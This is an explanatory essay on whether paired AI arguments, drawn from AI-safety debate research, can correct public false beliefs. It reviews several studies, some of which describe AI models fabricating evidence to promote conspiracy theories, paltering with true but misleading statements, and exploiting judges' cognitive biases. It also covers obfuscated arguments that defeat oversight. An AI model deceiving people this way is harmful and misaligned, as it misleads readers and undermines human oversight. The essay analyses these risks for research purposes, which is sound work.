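# Showing the Public Paired AI Arguments to Correct False Beliefs

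## What does it mean to show the public paired AI arguments?

Paired AI arguments are two short cases that an AI system writes about a disputed claim, one for it and one against it, which a reader sees together. The proposal is to show the public these pairs and let people judge for themselves, in the hope of correcting some of their false beliefs. The idea comes from AI safety research, where two models debate before a human judge. It also raises an old concern in journalism, that giving equal space to arguments of unequal strength misleads the audience.

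Suppose a reader asks whether homemade cloth masks block viruses less well than surgical ones. A chatbot would ordinarily just answer. Under the proposal, the reader instead gets two opposed cases, each with sources, and no verdict. One case might cite laboratory measurements of how many particles pass through each material, and the other might cite cloth masks with several layers and a close fit. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) lists this claim among the COVID-19 claims chosen for AI systems to argue over in front of human judges. Someone who correctly believes that masks protect people can still be wrong about whether one kind protects less than another.

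### The proposal and its neighbours

Showing the public paired AI arguments means giving the same person the cases for and against a claim, with equal prominence, and letting that person decide which is right. In the simplest version, each side writes once. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) used this version, having ChatGPT write a supporting and a refuting paragraph from the same Wikipedia passages and setting the two side by side. One true claim was that only one spacecraft has visited Neptune and that the planet has more than 13 moons. The refuting paragraph treated talk of future missions as proof that a second spacecraft had already been there, and cited Neptune's 14 moons as evidence against there being more than 13. A 2026 model would probably make a less clumsy case, which may not help the reader. In the fuller version, called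 AI debate, each side also answers the other over several rounds.

Paired arguments differ from a single balanced summary, in which the model weighs the arguments and gives the reader the result in one voice. In *Beyond the Monolithic Interface*, Ghosh, Kashif and colleagues (2026) object to that single voice because a polished, complete-looking answer gives people little reason to compare perspectives or look for gaps. They want interfaces that show several AI voices at once, and they warn that even a model capable of representing many views may merge them into one when it addresses the user. The drawback of their proposal is that readers must weigh the arguments themselves, though they usually know less than the model.

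In a corrective dialogue, one AI argues only against a belief that the designers think is false. In the procedure that Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) describe in *Just the Facts*, a participant names a conspiracy theory they find credible and explains why. A model restates the belief as one sentence, and the participant rates it from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). The AI then answers the participant's reasons with counterevidence over several turns, and the participant rates the sentence again. In one condition the researchers presented the exchange as a debate, but the participant debated the AI, and no second AI defended the theory.

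Anyone who favours paired arguments over corrective dialogue has to explain why an AI should argue for a belief already known to be false. One decent answer is that the designers may be wrong about which beliefs are false. Another is that some readers will distrust a tool designed on the assumption that they are wrong.

The remaining alternative is a plain answer with a confidence level, such as "probably true, 80% sure". *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) reports that detailed answers in a moderately confident tone shifted people's beliefs most. Users don't simply trust the verdict, however. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes a fact-checking study that gave participants the model's verdict, its certainty and two evidence passages they could open, and 64% opened both passages for every claim. Still, a plain answer leaves any checking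 to the user, while paired arguments give an opponent the job of finding faults.

### Where the idea comes from

The opponent was originally meant to help train AI systems. Developers commonly train a model by having people judge its outputs, which stops working once the outputs are too complicated for people to judge. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed having a second, equally capable model point out the flaws. They compared this to the board game Go, where a novice cannot tell whether a champion program's move is good but can let another copy of the program play against it to the end and then count the score. OpenAI's announcement of the proposal, also titled *AI safety via debate* (2018), used the more familiar comparison of expert witnesses arguing before a jury.

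Both texts use the example of choosing the best holiday destination. One agent answers Alaska and the other Bali. The judge leans towards Bali because it is warmer. The first agent replies that the judge's passport will not arrive in time, and the second replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. In each turn, an agent raises a fact the judge had overlooked, and the exchange ends when one side has no reply that it expects to change the judge's mind. The method depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They presented it as an empirical claim that could hold in some settings and fail in others.

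### How a debate runs

In the 2018 game, two agents see the same question and each states an answer, possibly the same one. They then take turns making statements, and a human judge reads the exchange and picks a winner. Each agent's only goal is to win. If the central claim holds, training on many such verdicts should therefore teach both agents to tell the truth convincingly.

Experimenters have since changed the rules of the debate game, mainly because they need to know which debater is wrong. They start from a question with one correct and one incorrect answer and assign each debater a side. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned sides to human debaters, many of them from a university debate team. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) required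 each AI debater to keep to a line of reasoning that matched its side, since models trained to be truthful might otherwise drift towards the same position in different words.

Next, both debaters write their openings at the same time, without seeing each other's. Carro and colleagues kept every round simultaneous because earlier work had found that judges can favour whoever speaks second. Michael and colleagues withheld the speeches until both debaters had submitted theirs, because the dishonest debater often took longer to write and judges could have used the delay as a clue.

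Each debater then reads the transcript so far and writes a rebuttal, usually a short one. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, allowed three rounds with 150 words per argument. Carro and colleagues allowed three turns of up to 100 words to keep human judges attentive. In some versions, the judge can question either side between rounds.

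Last is the verdict, either a choice or a probability. Michael and colleagues asked for a probability and scored it, with *p* the probability the judge gave to the correct answer and *t* the number of times the judge asked to continue:

score = log₂(*p*) − 0.05*t*

A judge loses about 0.15 points for ending on 90% for the right answer and about 3.3 for ending on 10%, so bluffing is a bad strategy. The second term deducts points for time, so a judge at 90% should ask for another round only if it is likely to add about three percentage points.

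A judge's accuracy after a debate means little without a comparison. The usual comparison is consultancy, which Michael and colleagues introduced. One expert argues for an assigned answer, which is right half the time, and the judge questions the expert before deciding. The consultant gets twice a debater's word limit, so that the judge reads as much in either format. Michael and colleagues meant consultancy to represent a worst case of training on human ratings, because if raters cannot tell true answers from convincing ones, the training rewards convincing ones. Consultancy understates the accuracy of the chatbot that a member of the public would otherwise consult, since the chatbot is right far more than half the time on most factual questions, so a debate format can beat consultancy by a wide margin and still be worse than a good direct answer.

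### When the judge is a member of the public

Members of the public are neither screened nor paid to read both arguments to the end. Rahman and colleagues screened 650 people to find 68 judges, then picked 51 for the debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and argued clearly. A session took about 11 minutes, and judges had to write comments during it. Even selected judges can stop too soon. In a third of the mistakes that Michael and colleagues analysed, the judge had ended the session after a single round or straight after switching sides, before the debaters could respond to the judge's final reasoning. A reader on a phone who reads the first argument and skips the second has in effect had a consultancy, where the judge hears only one side, and the page layout determines which side that is.

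People also arrive with loyalties. Much of the early work used questions about obscure science-fiction stories that the judges had not read, so that prior beliefs would not matter. In 91% of Michael and colleagues' debates, judges began nearly undecided, between 45% and 55%, but few people are that undecided about vaccines. Irving and colleagues had already listed belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether one likes its conclusion, among their reasons to worry.

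A less obvious change is that the verdict is no longer used to train a model. In the 2018 plan, users never needed to see an argument, because a trained system could simply state its answer. In the public version the argument is the whole product, and the pressure towards honesty that training was supposed to supply may be missing altogether. A developer can produce the format just by prompting an ordinary model to defend a side. Rahman and colleagues did roughly this, which was reasonable for an experiment about persuasion. They told the consultant to put winning ahead of absolute honesty, and they gave the models both accurate and misleading web sources to cite. Their judges could not consult the underlying articles, so the citations under a case about masks may guarantee very little, even though they look like a safeguard.

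The aim also shifts from a correct verdict to a more accurate belief. Someone whose confidence in a false claim drops from 95% to 60% would still judge it true, so a count of correct verdicts would show no improvement. But the squared distance between that person's belief and the truth would fall from 0.90 to 0.36.

### Which claims can be corrected

All of this assumes that the claim being argued over has a correct answer. When that answer is known, as in the comparison of cloth and surgical masks, a researcher can score readers against it. Rahman and colleagues took their claims from a dataset whose compilers had checked each one against journal articles, and they removed claims whose truth depended on the date.

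Other factual questions have an answer that experts have not yet agreed on, such as how the virus that causes COVID-19 first reached people. Without an agreed answer to score readers against, an outsider can't check whether a debate that moves a reader from one hypothesis to the other has corrected them. A tool can still correct overconfidence, including the false belief that experts have settled the question.

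Value questions, such as whether a city should require masks on buses, have no answer of this sort. The 2018 proposal could ignore this difference because the judge's own preferences determine the best destination in its holiday example. Millions of judges with different preferences have no such standard, and OpenAI left debates on value-laden questions for later testing. Two-sided formats may still help people see other perspectives and form an opinion on these questions. With that aim, Mibayashi, Urakawa and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Perspective Acquisition and Opinion Formation on Societal Issues*, had AI write 40 debates as rap battles, on topics from Japanese school competitions, and showed them to six people. Viewers didn't have to hold a false belief beforehand. "Correcting" a belief has a clear meaning only where the answer is known, which is a problem for the proposal because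 those are also the claims on which a direct answer is easiest to give.

### What a good tool would have to do

The first goal is accuracy. Reading the paired arguments should bring people's beliefs closer to the truth, and do so more than spending the same time on a direct answer or a web search.

The tool should also cause few harmful reversals, which are changes from a correct answer to a wrong one. Average accuracy can hide them. If 60 readers in 100 are right beforehand and 70 are right afterwards, ten may have switched to the correct answer, or 25 may have done so while 15 others switched to a wrong one. Rahman and colleagues print a transcript that includes a harmful reversal. The judge began by rejecting, with 53% confidence, the claim that men often have higher antibody levels than women after exposure to COVID-19. One debater said that men have higher levels at first, and the other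 replied that women's levels last longer. The judge ended 78% confident that the claim was true. This counts as a harmful reversal because the dataset labels the claim false, though the judge's final answer is defensible if the claim is read literally.

The effect should last, because a false belief that returns within a week has hardly been corrected. Rahman and colleagues took the final judgment as soon as the session ended, so they did not measure whether the effect lasted.

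Readers should also come away with an accurate idea of what experts think. Someone can judge the mask claim correctly and still think scientists are evenly split on it because the format gave each side equal space, a problem journalists call false balance.

The remaining test is whether those who control the agenda do so legitimately. Someone has to choose which claims are debated and write the motion, the exact sentence the two sides argue over. It is unremarkable for researchers to do both in an experiment. But a company or ministry that did both for millions of readers would be deciding which settled matters look debatable, and no accuracy score could show that it had the right to do so.

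## Why expect the true side to win, and does it?

People who hope that debates will make readers more accurate usually expect the true side to win more often than it loses. Their argument has three premises:

1. A lie is harder to defend than to expose.
2. An opponent as able as the liar will find the flaw in the lie.
3. The judge will recognise the flaw once the opponent points it out.

If all three hold, honest debaters beat liars most of the time, and a reader who sides with the winners will usually be right.

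Irving and colleagues used a game to show why the true side might win. Two players can see a photograph of a cat or a dog, but the judge cannot. One player has to lie about the animal, and each may show the judge a single pixel. Suppose the honest player says that a small rectangle contains the cat's green eye. The liar answers that the green is a blade of grass and the animal is a dog. The honest player points out that grass would also show at the top or bottom of the rectangle, so the liar needs another story. Eventually they disagree about one pixel, and the honest player reveals it. A lie has to fit the surrounding facts, and each change to the story gives the opponent something new to check. The researchers played informally and found it extremely difficult to lie against someone who knew the game.

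Irving and colleagues also built a version for software, with handwritten digits instead of pets. The judge, an image classifier, named the right digit 59.4% of the time when shown six random pixels. When two programs chose the pixels, one arguing for the right digit and the other for a wrong one, the right digit won 88.9% of the time. That figure fell to 74.4% if the liar did not have to name a digit in advance. Paired arguments also commit each side in advance, because the motion fixes what it must defend. But the pixels in both games were real, and the liar could only choose which ones to show. Irving and colleagues accept that debate needs such evidence, since two people cannot usefully argue about a coin toss if nobody shows the coin. A reader of two cases about masks sees only descriptions of evidence, and one of them may be made up.

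### What a truth advantage is worth

How far a debate should move a reader depends on its truth advantage, the extra persuasive force that a case has because its conclusion is true. Take a reader who gives a true claim only a 20% chance of being true. She reads both sides and finds the case for the claim stronger. If that outcome is three times as likely for a true claim as for a false one, by Bayes' rule she should multiply her odds by three:

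new odds = (0.20 / 0.80) × 3 = 0.75, so new probability = 0.75 / 1.75 ≈ 43%

If the true and false sides win equally often, the multiplier is 1 and she should stay at 20%, however good the debate was. In the digit game, the true side won about 8 times as often as the false side, and a multiplier of 8 would take her to 67%.

Even after the 3-to-1 debate, she still thinks the claim is probably false. The true side also loses one such debate in four, after which she should drop to about 8%. Averaged over wins and losses, readers like her move from 20% to 34%. A second debate with the same result would take her from 43% to 69%, but only if it were independent of the first. Two runs of the same models on the same motion will probably repeat many of the same arguments.

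The reader also has to know the ratio. If she mistakes a 1-to-1 debate for a 3-to-1 debate, she will end at 43% or 8% and feel that she has learned something, even though the result amounts to a coin toss.

### Is a lie harder to defend?

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI is better at persuading people of true conclusions than of false ones. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans rated a conspiracy theory from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation with an AI. This was the same format as a corrective dialogue, but participants chose a theory they were unsure about, and the researchers randomly assigned the AI to argue for or against it. An automated fact-check classed 91% of the theories as false and 2% as true, so an AI arguing for a theory was usually arguing for a falsehood.

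In the first experiment, 1,092 people talked to a version of GPT-4o that lacked its usual safeguards. Their belief in the theory, which averaged about 55 at the start, rose by 13.6 points when the AI argued for it and fell by 12.1 when the AI argued against it. The difference between those two changes is small enough to be due to chance. In the second experiment, the researchers used the standard version of GPT-4o, which misled people about as readily and as effectively.

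The table below shows how beliefs changed in these and later conversations. The last column shows the share of the AI's checkable claims that were false when it argued for the theory.

| Experiment and model | Change when arguing for | Change when arguing against | False claims when arguing for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: GPT-4o without safeguards | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| 2: standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
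| 3: standard GPT-4o, accurate claims only | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |
| 4: Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
| 4: Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |
| 4: Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |

Participants in the first experiment also rated the misleading AI more highly. They rated the strength of its arguments 4.11 out of 5, compared with 3.84 for the AI that argued against the theory, and said it gave them more new information. Their trust in AI also rose more. They found the misleading AI less adversarial, and Costello and colleagues suggest this may be because people had picked theories they found partly credible, so the misleading AI was agreeing with them while the other was contradicting them.

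Large shifts in belief were more common towards the truth than away from it, which the averages don't show. In the first experiment, 16% of participants moved by 40 points or more when the AI argued against the theory, compared with 7% when it argued in favour. The misleading AI persuaded many people that there might be some truth in their theory, while the AI arguing against the theory persuaded fewer people to give theirs up. The two sides differed more in their effect on what people were willing to repeat in public. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote a mock social media post before and after the conversation. Arguments against the theory cut the share who would post in its favour by 23.9 percentage points, while arguments for it raised that share by less than nine points with any model.

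Corrections also worked. After the misleading conversations, the researchers told participants that the AI had misled them, and a second AI conversation rebutted the false claims. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its starting level. One participant in the second experiment began at 49% belief in the theory that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour, rose to 99% after the AI invented evidence for it, and fell to 10% after the correction. This is the closest the study comes to a debate, because the same person met the false case and then the rebuttal. But participants knew which side had lied, and a page of paired arguments can't include that information without giving readers the verdict.

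The study didn't test what happens when someone hears both sides on equal terms, and belief changes may not simply add up. Still, shifts of 13.6 points one way and 12.1 the other look much more like a 1-to-1 debate than a 3-to-1 debate.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) did find a truth advantage, but one of limited use. AI persuaders did equally well with true and false claims when people began with low confidence. They did worse with false claims only in conversation, and only when people were already confident of the truth. This advantage is useful because it should mean fewer people are talked out of correct beliefs. But it does little for people who are unsure, and the simplest paired arguments don't involve conversation.

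In the one experiment that compared human and AI persuaders, the truth advantage was also larger for the humans, and it was statistically significant only for them. This may be because a skilled persuader can argue any case well, while a weak one depends more on having the facts on their side. If so, the advantage will shrink as models become more persuasive, unless something else keeps them truthful.

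### Giving an AI the false side

The 2018 design let both debaters give the same answer or argue that the question was too hard to settle, so neither had to lie. Irving and colleagues saw this as a reason for optimism because they were not training anyone to deceive. Paired arguments remove this protection, since whenever the claim has a correct answer, the format assigns one AI to defend the wrong one.

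In their third experiment, Costello and colleagues told standard GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments, whichever side it was on. That one instruction produced the asymmetry that debate depends on, reducing the model's ability to raise belief in a conspiracy theory by about two thirds while hardly changing its ability to lower belief.

Part of the drop came from the model making no real attempt to promote the theory in about 15% of the conversations in which it was supposed to. Belief fell by 14.4 points in these conversations, where the model often began by laying out the facts and ended up arguing against the theory. In the fourth experiment, the researchers told GPT-5.2 to promote the theory, allowed it to invent evidence and gave it no instruction to be accurate. It still argued against the theory in 62.5% of cases and refused in another 15.6%. Belief among the people assigned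 to hear its case for the theory fell by 14 points on average.

When GPT-4o did stay on the false side and stick to accurate claims, it kept 64% of the persuasive effect it had without the instruction. It could still stress suggestive facts, leave out context, or place two true statements together so that readers drew a false conclusion. Philosophers and psychologists call this paltering. Paltering is hard to police because a sentence-by-sentence fact-check will find little to correct. Even in the most accurate quarter of conversations, belief in the theories rose by more than ten points in each of the first two experiments and by about five in the third.

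A designer therefore has to choose whether to require the AI to be truthful. A truthful AI will argue the false side weakly and sometimes change sides, so the reader may get one strong case and one weak one, or two cases against the claim. This is probably good for accuracy, but paired arguments were meant partly to reach people who distrust a tool built to correct them, and those people may well conclude that the debate is rigged. An AI that isn't required to be truthful will argue the false side forcefully, but between 41% and 89% of its claims may be false, going by the three models in the fourth experiment that followed their instructions. The tool would then be giving readers invented evidence they might never have seen otherwise.

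Requiring accuracy from both sides seems clearly better to me for readers who want the truth, but it changes the argument for debate, because the true side's advantage would then come from the instruction rather than the contest. The instruction works only as far as the model can tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones, and a model that can do that can often just answer the question. Paired arguments then add something in two situations: when the model has the individual facts right but may be wrong about what follows from them, and when the reader would not accept the model's answer.

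### Flaws that the opponent cannot find

An opponent can be as capable as the liar and know that the liar is wrong, but still be unable to find the mistake. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes this problem in tests of debate with human debaters and judges on physics questions. Debaters with the wrong answer could build long arguments in which neither side knew which step contained the fatal error. Researchers call these obfuscated arguments.

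Barnes and Christiano explain the idea with a very large number whose prime factors nobody has found. The honest debater uses a standard test to prove that the factors exist. The dishonest debater picks a value X and says that there are no prime factors below X and none above it. At least one of these statements is false, but an opponent who could reliably say which one would be able to find the factors. The honest debater can reply only that there must be a mistake somewhere, and the dishonest debater can say the same about the honest proof. Barnes and Christiano doubt that this trick would succeed, because the two arguments look so different, but they saw no such difference in the physics debates.

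To build such an argument, the dishonest debater picks a supporting claim that is probably true if their answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if it is wrong. They argue for it as an honest person would, then do the same with the next claim. After enough steps, the argument probably contains several false assumptions that look plausible. Spot checks won't reliably catch them. If one step in a hundred is wrong and the judge has time to check five, there is a 95% chance that all five will be sound, as they would be in an honest argument.

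A 150-word case about cloth masks may depend on a hundred steps that it doesn't state. For example, whether "A review of forty trials found no difference" is true depends on how the reviewers chose the trials, measured infection and handled people who dropped out. An opponent with another 150 words can say that something is probably wrong with the review, but could say the same if the review were sound.

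Theorists have responded by changing the opponent's task. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, propose a game in which one AI, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller claims, and the other, the estimator, only assigns each a probability. The prover must then pick one of these probabilities and argue that it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that smaller claim. If a dishonest argument is so obscure that neither AI can locate the flaw, the estimator can give low probabilities to many of the claims and the prover can't show that any particular probability is wrong, so the obscurity now hurts the prover's case.

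Some correct arguments also lose, because the prover needs a *stable* argument, one whose conclusion does not change when the probabilities of the smaller claims change slightly. Brown-Cohen and colleagues think this requirement is reasonable when fallible people judge each step, since a conclusion that depends on many imprecise judgements all being exactly right deserves suspicion. An early version of their main theorem was wrong because of how it defined stability, and a version from July 2026 corrects the definition.

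Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, achieve stronger guarantees with simpler rules, and their example is close to what a public tool would face. Suppose everyone agrees to accept a claim if most published papers on it are sound and support it. Alice, who defends the claim, says that two thirds of the papers do. If the claim is false, at most half of them do, so she is wrong about at least one sixth of all the papers. Her opponent Bob picks a paper at random from those she has counted as support, and his chance of picking a bad one is at least

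(1/6) / (2/3) = 1/4

Ten such picks would expose her about 94% of the time, however many papers there are. But if Alice says 50 of 99 papers support her, a single bad paper would overturn her majority, and Bob might have to check all 50 to find it. The rules let Bob win by objecting that her case is too sensitive to small errors.

This method saves even more checking when the smaller claims also need breaking up. With 99 papers or pieces of evidence at each of three levels, a full check would involve almost a million items. Bob's chance of following false claims through all three levels is at least 1 in 64 on each attempt, so a few hundred attempts will almost certainly find an error. Li and colleagues also prove that honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does, and that no rules can do substantially better without assuming more about how human judgement works.

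These are advances on the problem that Barnes and Christiano found, but I don't expect them to solve it on a web page with two short essays, where nobody breaks up claims or samples papers. They also start from an agreed rule, such as trusting most of the literature, which sceptical readers often dispute. And the proofs take the human's answer to the final small question as given, so someone still has to decide whether one paper is sound.

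Both debaters may also be wrong in the same way. A developer would naturally use the same model for both sides, and if that model has learned something false, neither copy is likely to challenge it. The reader then sees two opponents agree on the false claim and takes that as confirmation. More rounds won't help, because neither copy will raise the objection in those either.

An experiment with four models suggests that the trouble goes beyond missed objections. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) recorded each model's answers to moral and opinion questions, kept 145 questions on which the answers stayed the same after rewording, and had the models debate both sides before an AI judge. Every model was more persuasive when it defended the answer it had given beforehand. However, when another AI compared individual arguments, it rated those against a model's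 own answer as clearer and more relevant. When the models could choose which side to defend, they often argued against their own answer if the researchers described a judge who held the opposite view.

Carro and colleagues read the persuasion result as support for the idea that lying is harder than refuting a lie. The result may be less reassuring than that, because their questions had no right answers. They measured an advantage for whichever side the model already agreed with, which helps the truth when the model is right but hurts it when the model is wrong. If the side the model agrees with is favoured 3 to 1, a reader who gives a true claim a 20% chance will usually end at 8% if the model is wrong about that claim. Using models from two different developers should reduce the problem, though models trained on much the same text will probably share some mistakes.

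### Flaws that the judge does not notice

Even if the opponent points out the flaw, the judge still has to recognise it. People sometimes do. In a 2026 experiment, Carro and colleagues found that human judges corrected their judgements through debate. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested how easily style can interfere with this.

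They took four detective stories with known solutions and had one AI accuse the real culprit while another accused an innocent suspect. Both had to keep to the facts of the story. The researchers then rewrote one side's arguments to exploit one of four human weaknesses:

- anchoring, the pull of whatever information comes first;
- a tendency to overlook logical fallacies;
- respect for jargon;
- a preference for longer answers.

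The other side's text stayed the same. The researchers produced 68 debates. Each of 369 participants read one and named who they thought was the culprit, with a 50-cent bonus for a correct answer. The researchers had registered their main hypothesis in advance.

Across the four techniques, the rewriting moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used it (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). Estimates for single techniques ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for length, but none was statistically significant alone. The study therefore shows an effect for the pooled techniques but not which of them work. The researchers also kept only rewritten debates that changed the verdict of at least one AI judge, so the effect is probably larger than it would be for a random sample of bad rhetoric.

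An 8.6-point shift would reduce a true side's win rate from 60% to about 51% if its opponent used these techniques, and readers would then learn almost nothing from the debate about which side is true. Only 30% of participants correctly identified the manipulated side, and only 11% identified the technique. Those who identified the side chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% among the rest, so noticing the manipulation seems to help.

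The order of speaking seemed to matter more than any of the techniques. Judges were right 63% of the time when the true side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. But there were only four stories, and each kept the same order throughout, so the suspects accused first may simply have looked guiltier. An AI judge in the 2025 experiment by Carro and colleagues instead leaned towards whoever spoke second. A page has to put one case first. Showing half the readers each order would stop the layout from favouring one side overall, but it wouldn't make any individual reader less susceptible to the order.

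Together, those two figures mean the judges were right about 52% of the time, barely better than guessing. The mysteries were meant to be hard, and for the innocent suspect the researchers had chosen the one earlier readers most often blamed. Still, neither debater could invent facts, the opponent could reply, and the judges had to go through every speech before voting. Liu and colleagues considered showing users competing AI arguments to protect them from persuasive falsehoods, and concluded that it would not necessarily reduce the risk. More promisingly, participants who explained their verdict by physical evidence were right 77% of the time, against 46% for the others. Prompting judges to look for such evidence might help, or perhaps better judges look for it anyway.

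People are even worse at noticing false statements. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations, most of them about British policy questions. AI beat ordinary people by 8.2 percentage points and beat elite competitive debaters, including four world champions, by 4.6. The debaters had chosen the issues and prepared for about eight hours. After two coaching sessions with the AI that had beaten them, they were still 4.1 points behind.

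Human persuaders matched the AI only when the researchers limited it to messages of about 50 words, sent at human typing speed. That cut its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across all the human and AI groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion very well, and the number of *accurate* claims predicted it less well. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether listeners felt their partner had lied or made things up. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 when the researchers asked again five to ten months later, but that is little help to a reader weighing two cases today.

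Models are also less accurate when they make more claims. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study published in *Science*, reports three experiments in which 76,977 people in Britain discussed political issues with 19 models. The researchers checked 466,769 of the models' claims. The most persuasive instruction was to supply plenty of facts and evidence, which raised persuasion by 27% over simply telling the model to be persuasive. With this instruction, 62% of claims by the March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% with other instructions. For the combination of model, training and instructions the researchers estimated to be most persuasive, 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with an average of 16%.

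The false claims do not seem to have made the arguments persuasive. When the researchers told one model to fabricate information, it made slightly more false claims and was no more persuasive. Apparently a model that tries to include more and more facts runs short of accurate ones. This is fairly good news for paired arguments, because a rule against false claims need not make the honest side less persuasive. But false claims don't seem to make a persuader less convincing either, so when each side is trying to win, both have reason to make many claims, even if some are false.

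An equal word limit takes away part of that incentive, since neither side can overwhelm the other with material. But it also makes replying harder, because a false claim about a study may take ten words and explaining what the study found may take forty. A debater with 100 words can then answer only two or three claims. Irving and colleagues wanted judges to treat one exposed flaw as enough to lose the debate, which would solve this problem. But they warned that judges might find this unnatural, and might still believe a debater's moving argument after the opponent had shown that a weaker argument from the same debater was misleading.

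## Do people judge claims more accurately after an AI debate, and compared with what?

In two experiments, people judged factual claims more accurately after an AI debate than before it. Rahman and colleagues measured a gain of 7 percentage points on disputed claims about COVID-19, and Carro and colleagues measured 16 points on claims about unfamiliar science. Consultancy, in which one AI argues for an assigned answer, produced no overall gain in either experiment. However, neither experiment included an ordinary chatbot trying to give the right answer, which most readers would otherwise use. The published figures suggest that such a chatbot would usually help them more than a debate would.

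Earlier experiments often gave debaters a text that the judge could not see. In that setting, judges in the study by Michael and colleagues were right 84% of the time after debates between people and 74% of the time after consultancy. Human judges in the study by Khan and colleagues were right 88% of the time after AI debates. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) used weaker AI models as judges and added a baseline in which the judge answered alone. When the debaters had no hidden text, judges were not consistently more accurate after a debate than they were alone.

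### Debates about COVID-19

Rahman and colleagues recruited Americans online and divided them by their existing beliefs about COVID-19. Half accepted the scientific mainstream, and half were sceptics who thought that the virus was man-made and that masks and vaccines don't work. In each session, a judge read a claim, marked it true or false and gave a confidence from 0 to 100. The judge then spent three rounds with either two GPT-4o debaters or one GPT-4o consultant, asking them questions, before answering again. All 68 judges did consultancy sessions and 51 of them later judged debates, which produced 448 usable sessions of each kind.

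The table shows the percentage of right answers before and after.

| Judges | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2 | 70.1 | 61.4 | 60.0 |
| Mainstream | 64.2 | 71.1 | 63.4 | 55.9 |
| Sceptical | 62.0 | 69.0 | 59.3 | 64.3 |

Debate improved accuracy by about 7 points among both mainstream judges and sceptics. Rahman and colleagues stress that mainstream judges scored 15.2 points higher after debate than after consultancy, but about half of that gap arose because consultancy made them less accurate. When a consultant argued against a right answer, mainstream judges abandoned it 60% of the time and sceptics 39% of the time. Perhaps people who trust official advice also more readily trust an adviser with citations. Sceptics scored only 4.7 points higher after debate than after consultancy, which could be due to chance. The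 difference between the two groups could also be due to chance, according to a statistical model that allowed for repeated judgements by the same person.

Debate's lead comes almost entirely from harmful reversals. Among mainstream judges, 8.6% of debate sessions ended in one, compared with 22.9% of consultancy sessions. The published percentages also make it possible to work out the counts for all judges together:

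| Format | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 74 of 165 (45%) | 43 of 283 (15%) |
| Consultancy | 79 of 173 (46%) | 85 of 275 (31%) |

Debate corrected wrong answers no more often than consultancy, in which judges heard from an adviser who was wrong half the time. Its benefit was that fewer judges gave up a right answer. That is useful, but the proposal is meant to correct false beliefs, and those judges didn't hold one. Among judges who were wrong and at least 70% confident, debate corrected 33% and consultancy 42%, though this difference could also be due to chance.

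Judges' confidence matched the truth better after debate than after consultancy, but still not very well. It is usually measured with the Brier score, the average squared gap between someone's stated confidence and the outcome, so lower is better. Judges scored 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy, while someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. The debate judges would have scored better, at 0.21, if they had given the same answers but put 70% on every one instead of varying their confidence.

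The comparison between the two formats is also flawed because the consultancy sessions came first and the researchers picked the debate judges from the more thoughtful participants. The debate judges were therefore more practised and probably more careful. They don't seem to have known more about COVID-19, since the two sets of sessions began at 63% and 61%, but they may have been better at weighing arguments. These differences could account for some of debate's 10-point lead. They matter less for the 7-point gain, which compares the same people before and after, although less careful readers might gain less.

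The published version of the study adds human judges on climate change. Across the two subjects, Rahman and colleagues report that judges were 4 to 10 points more accurate after debate than after consultancy. The 10-point difference was for COVID-19 claims, so the difference for climate claims was apparently about 4 points.

### Debates about unfamiliar science

Carro and colleagues avoided the problem of practice by showing each person a single debate. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, covering ten developments in science and technology that few people know well. The topics included supersonic aircraft and mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary cells. About half the participants began with a false general belief about their topic, such as that supersonic aircraft have never existed. Participants picked the statement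 they thought was true, read a three-turn debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and picked again.

The share of participants who picked the true statement rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate, a statistically significant increase (p = .028, adjusted for the number of tests). After consultancy, the share went from 51.3% to 48.8%. The study's 507 participants were spread over five conditions, and the percentages imply about 92 people in the debate condition and 80 in consultancy.

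The 16-point gain probably overstates the debate's effect. The debate group started well below 50%, the score expected from random guessing, so its average would have risen by nearly 9 points even if everyone had ignored the debate and guessed at random. The group finished with about 53 right answers out of 92. Guessing would give 46 on average, so luck could explain the final score.

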